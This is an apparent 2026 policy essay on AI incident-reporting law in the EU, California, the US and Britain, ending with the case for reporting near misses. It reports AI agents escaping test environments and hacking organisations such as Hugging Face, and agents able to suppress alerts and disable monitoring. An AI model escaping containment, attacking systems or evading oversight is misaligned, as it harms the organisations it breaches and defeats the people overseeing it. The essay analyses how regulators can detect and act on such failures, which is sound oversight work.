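The AI Office first used its powers on 29 August, when it sent more than 30 companies formal requests for information about copyright and summaries of training data. A separate set of requests covered safety, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* notes that the Commission has not named the companies that received them, though they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The figure of 30 companies is therefore a poor guide to how widely the EU has enforced its safety rules.

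On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's breakouts, in which their models had left their test environments and attacked other organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still had no overall picture of how many there had been or which had happened in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said the Commission had learned of some from the press, and that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. Even with a duty to report, a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed.

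Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies. Four months after gaining its powers, it had questioned both companies but had not announced an order to correct anything.

The Commission may also face a dispute over whether the Act applies, because the Act exempts research and the breakouts happened during tests. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that legal experts raised this doubt in October. A Commission official answered that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the European market, as happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, the AI Office could act on a containment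 failure only after the model had escaped. Bloomberg's sources suggest a more useful argument, that a breakout may show the company failed to assess the risk properly during its internal research.

### What counts as a serious incident

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, but it may not have been required to. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, list what makes an incident serious under the Act: death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that "property" here seems to mean physical objects, and the attack damaged none. The Commission's guidelines say serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but they are not binding. The definition also leaves out near misses, such as when a pharmacist talks a customer out of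 stopping her tablets.

In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object instead that the draft guidelines on Article 73 assume that one system causes an incident in a single event. They cite the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems reacted to one another and wiped nearly a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes, and a cyberattack in which the attackers split the work into harmless-looking tasks for Claude, so that no single task would clearly have been reportable. They expected the guidelines to take effect in August 2026, but the delay to the high-risk rules gives the Commission time to change the guidelines.

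Their criticism is especially serious for common-cause failures. Suppose 40 pharmacy chains rent the same model, and after an update each chain's assistant gives two customers bad advice about stopping a medicine. Each chain sees two minor lapses and reports neither. Only somebody who could see all 80 cases would recognise a fault in the model. The AI company could do so if its customers reported their cases to it, but a form that covers one system and one event would not prompt them to. The breakouts also fit the form badly. According to ECO, two OpenAI models produced more than 700 agents, which worked together to break into Hugging Face.

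### California's reporting threshold

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses catastrophic risks from AI. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the listed incidents involve actual harm, but a developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, even if no harm results. This applies only when the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

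This clause could in principle cover an unlisted failure before anyone was hurt, but the bar is high. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, notes that California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the reporting threshold. Fischer and Presta say that no breakout so far has clearly met it. New York and Illinois will set a shorter deadline of 72 hours when their laws take effect at the start of 2027, but they use essentially the same definition, so the shorter deadline won't help with incidents that fall below the threshold.

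SB 53 gives officials access to part of the safety argument. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and send summaries to the state describing the risks from models they use internally. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, describe such measures as a way to generate evidence. But the law gives nobody the power to order a model off the market, and its maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company that can afford to stop training for 11 days. California added a law on AI auditing in September 2026, too late to affect how officials handled the July attack.

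### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November. He relies instead on general laws that long predate AI. He argues that OpenAI's practices are a "public nuisance", meaning they endanger the public, and that the company broke the state's law against unfair and fraudulent business practices by misleading people about its safeguards. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

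OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions.

General laws like these let Bonta act on a failure that SB 53 did not cover, and before anyone had been physically hurt. One drawback is delay. Bonta sued almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, and a court may take years to reach a judgment. Another is that his argument depends on showing that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* quotes his office's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. That argument seems strong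 for the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI's staff had seen an agent reach the internet in May. It would be much weaker against a company that had searched carefully and still missed a hazard.

A lawsuit can also force a company to reveal documents. Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about other incidents. If a judge orders OpenAI to answer them, the state may learn more about the company's internal safety reasoning than it would have through SB 53.

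### A voluntary accord in Washington

Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires companies to report breakouts. Hacking law doesn't make up for this, because prosecutors have to prove that somebody intentionally entered a computer without permission, and a breakout may happen without anyone intending it. Companies have therefore decided for themselves when to disclose breakouts. When an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, OpenAI waited a month and then wrote to a general public inbox. After Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, Google told the public nearly two months later, and only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

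In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Fischer and Presta say commits them to four layers of controls and audits. An auditor with good access could find an unlisted failure before it hurt anyone. But the Accord is voluntary, so if an auditor tells a company to stop and it refuses, neither the auditor nor the White House can compel it under the Accord. A bill in Congress would go further. *Congress moves at tech pace: the FRONTIER Act*, a post on LessWrong, describes its main parts as transparency rules, independent audits, incident reporting, an emergency power for the government, and limits on state laws in the same areas. The government could use the emergency power against unlisted failures if Congress drafted its trigger broadly enough. The limits on state laws might remove some of California's current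 tools.

### Britain's missing power to stop

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested models that European regulators could not access, but it cannot order anyone to do anything. In September, a parliamentary committee found that British regulators have no power to test AI systems before release or to block a dangerous one, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. Regulators of particular industries can still act on how a business uses AI. The pharmacy regulator could presumably tell the chain to improve its website, but it could not make the AI company change the model.

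In November 2026 another committee of MPs, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, proposed a remedy in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in British law. It found, among other things, that companies need not have their safety claims independently verified or report incidents, and that no official can halt a deployment. The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the government's assessment of a model differs from the company's. Developers told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the companies use different thresholds and decide for themselves whether they have met them.

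The committee wants a new regulator, separate from the institute, that could:

- order outside checks of what developers claim about safety;
- halt risky training runs and tests;
- postpone or forbid a system's release;
- suspend a service whose risks its developer cannot control.

It would also require a fresh assessment after any material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. This is broader than Google's rule for reassessing its models, which depends on increased capability. For example, if the pharmacy chain let its assistant place orders, the change of use alone would require a fresh assessment.

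These powers would pass the test for unlisted failures if the regulator could use them whenever a risk was out of control. But the committee also wants ministers to define unacceptable harms and risk thresholds. These definitions would give companies certainty, and HSE's enforcement model shows that an agreed benchmark is useful. But if the regulator could stop a system only for a harm on the ministers' list, the law would have the same weakness as a safety case with an incomplete hazard log. Parliament could avoid this by adding a general ground for intervention, such as NHTSA's "unreasonable risk".

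The government has not accepted a power to stop. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told the committee in a September letter that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out four principles for an international agreement: human control, transparency with rapid reporting of incidents, independent verification, and AI for good. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) printed the exchange, in which Burnham suggested that the independent experts might work inside the laboratories.

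Burnham indicated that common international principles should come before a British AI law, for which the government has no timetable. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he hopes for agreement at a G20 summit in November 2027 but accepts that governments may need to start on safeguards sooner. The committee had warned that pursuing an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home. This warning seems right, because a domestic power to suspend a service would not stop Britain from agreeing common rules later, and without that power Britain will depend on companies' consent for at least another year.

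### The case for reporting near misses

Every one of these authorities has to hear about a failure before it can act. In GovAI's brief, Kara observes that the public learned of the recent breakouts only from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the organisations they breached. He makes seven recommendations:

1. Companies should have to report near misses as well as harm.
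2. The duty should cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Independent investigators should examine serious incidents and serious near misses.
4. Investigators should be able to trace an agent reliably to whoever runs it.
5. The law should specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Regulators should try out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
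7. Developers should have to plan how they will fix a failure, somebody should check that they did, and the rest of the industry should learn from it.

Near misses are valuable because they are more common than injuries. If one dangerous conversation in 50 ends with an injured patient, a regulator who hears only about injuries will miss 49 warnings, on average, before the first report. A near miss may also be the only evidence of an unlisted failure before somebody is hurt. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) accordingly defines an incident as an event that caused harm or could have caused it.

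The Hugging Face attack also shows why the recommendation on tracing agents matters. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous agent had broken in, and OpenAI announced five days later that its own models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). If the developer had been less forthcoming, the public might never have known whose agent it was.

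OpenAI let outsiders investigate afterwards. Kara says that the voluntary investigations of recent incidents produced concrete lessons, but that their limited scope left important questions open. European law does not require an independent investigation either. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had earlier proposed a permanent agency to investigate AI incidents. The NTSB is an obvious model because it can investigate a crash without having to defend its own past regulatory decisions. An AI agency would also need a right to the data, because investigators invited by a company can see only what the company agrees to show them.

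### Cost, capture and candour

The first objection is that a regulator could not study every near miss. Suppose a model holds a billion conversations a day and comes close to harming somebody in one of every million. Its developer would have 1,000 near misses to report each day, or 365,000 a year. A regulator with 30 analysts, each studying ten reports a day for 220 working days a year, would get through 66,000. The rest would go unread, perhaps including the important ones. A sensible rule would require a full report on each new type of near miss and only a monthly count for known types. The regulator would then spend most of its time on failures that no safety case had listed. Companies would need agreed rules for sorting near misses into types, since a company could otherwise hide a new failure by classifying it as a known type.

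Some critics fear regulatory capture, in which the companies a regulator oversees come to shape its decisions. A House of Lords committee called this risk "real and growing" in a report on language models, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). Large companies can afford compliance departments, so heavy reporting duties may protect them from smaller rivals. American bills often reduce this problem by covering only models above a high training threshold, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes.

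A threshold does not make a regulator less dependent on what the companies know. A regulator that cannot test a model has to rely on what its developer says. America's federal centre for testing AI receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The risk of capture is therefore a better argument for paying a regulator's own experts properly than for leaving companies to judge themselves.

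The hardest objection is that penalties discourage candid reports. Bonta's complaint against OpenAI quotes the company's own disclosures, including its report in October that internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A lawyer at another AI company might reasonably conclude that it should publish less. An invented case shows how strong the incentive can be. Suppose that reporting an incident will cost a company $10 million in lawsuits and lost business. If the company stays silent, there is a 20% chance that outsiders find out, in which case it pays the same $10 million plus a fine for hiding the incident. Silence is the cheaper choice unless:

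0.2 × (10 + fine) > 10

The fine would have to exceed $40 million, far above SB 53's limit of $1 million per violation. If outsiders had a 50% chance of finding out, a fine of just over $10 million would be enough. A safe harbour would instead lower the cost of reporting. If it cut that cost to $2 million, the company would break even with no fine.

IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes both protection from liability that arises from taking part in its reporting scheme and penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Aviation already does something similar. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to NASA's confidential reporting scheme can usually avoid a penalty, and the law bars the use of the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

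A safe harbour can encourage honesty or merely reward carelessness, depending on its terms. It should protect what a company discloses in its report, but it should not stop an injured customer from suing or a regulator from suspending a service that is still dangerous. A company that reported the advice about heart tablets would then avoid a fine because it came forward, but it would still have to fix the model.
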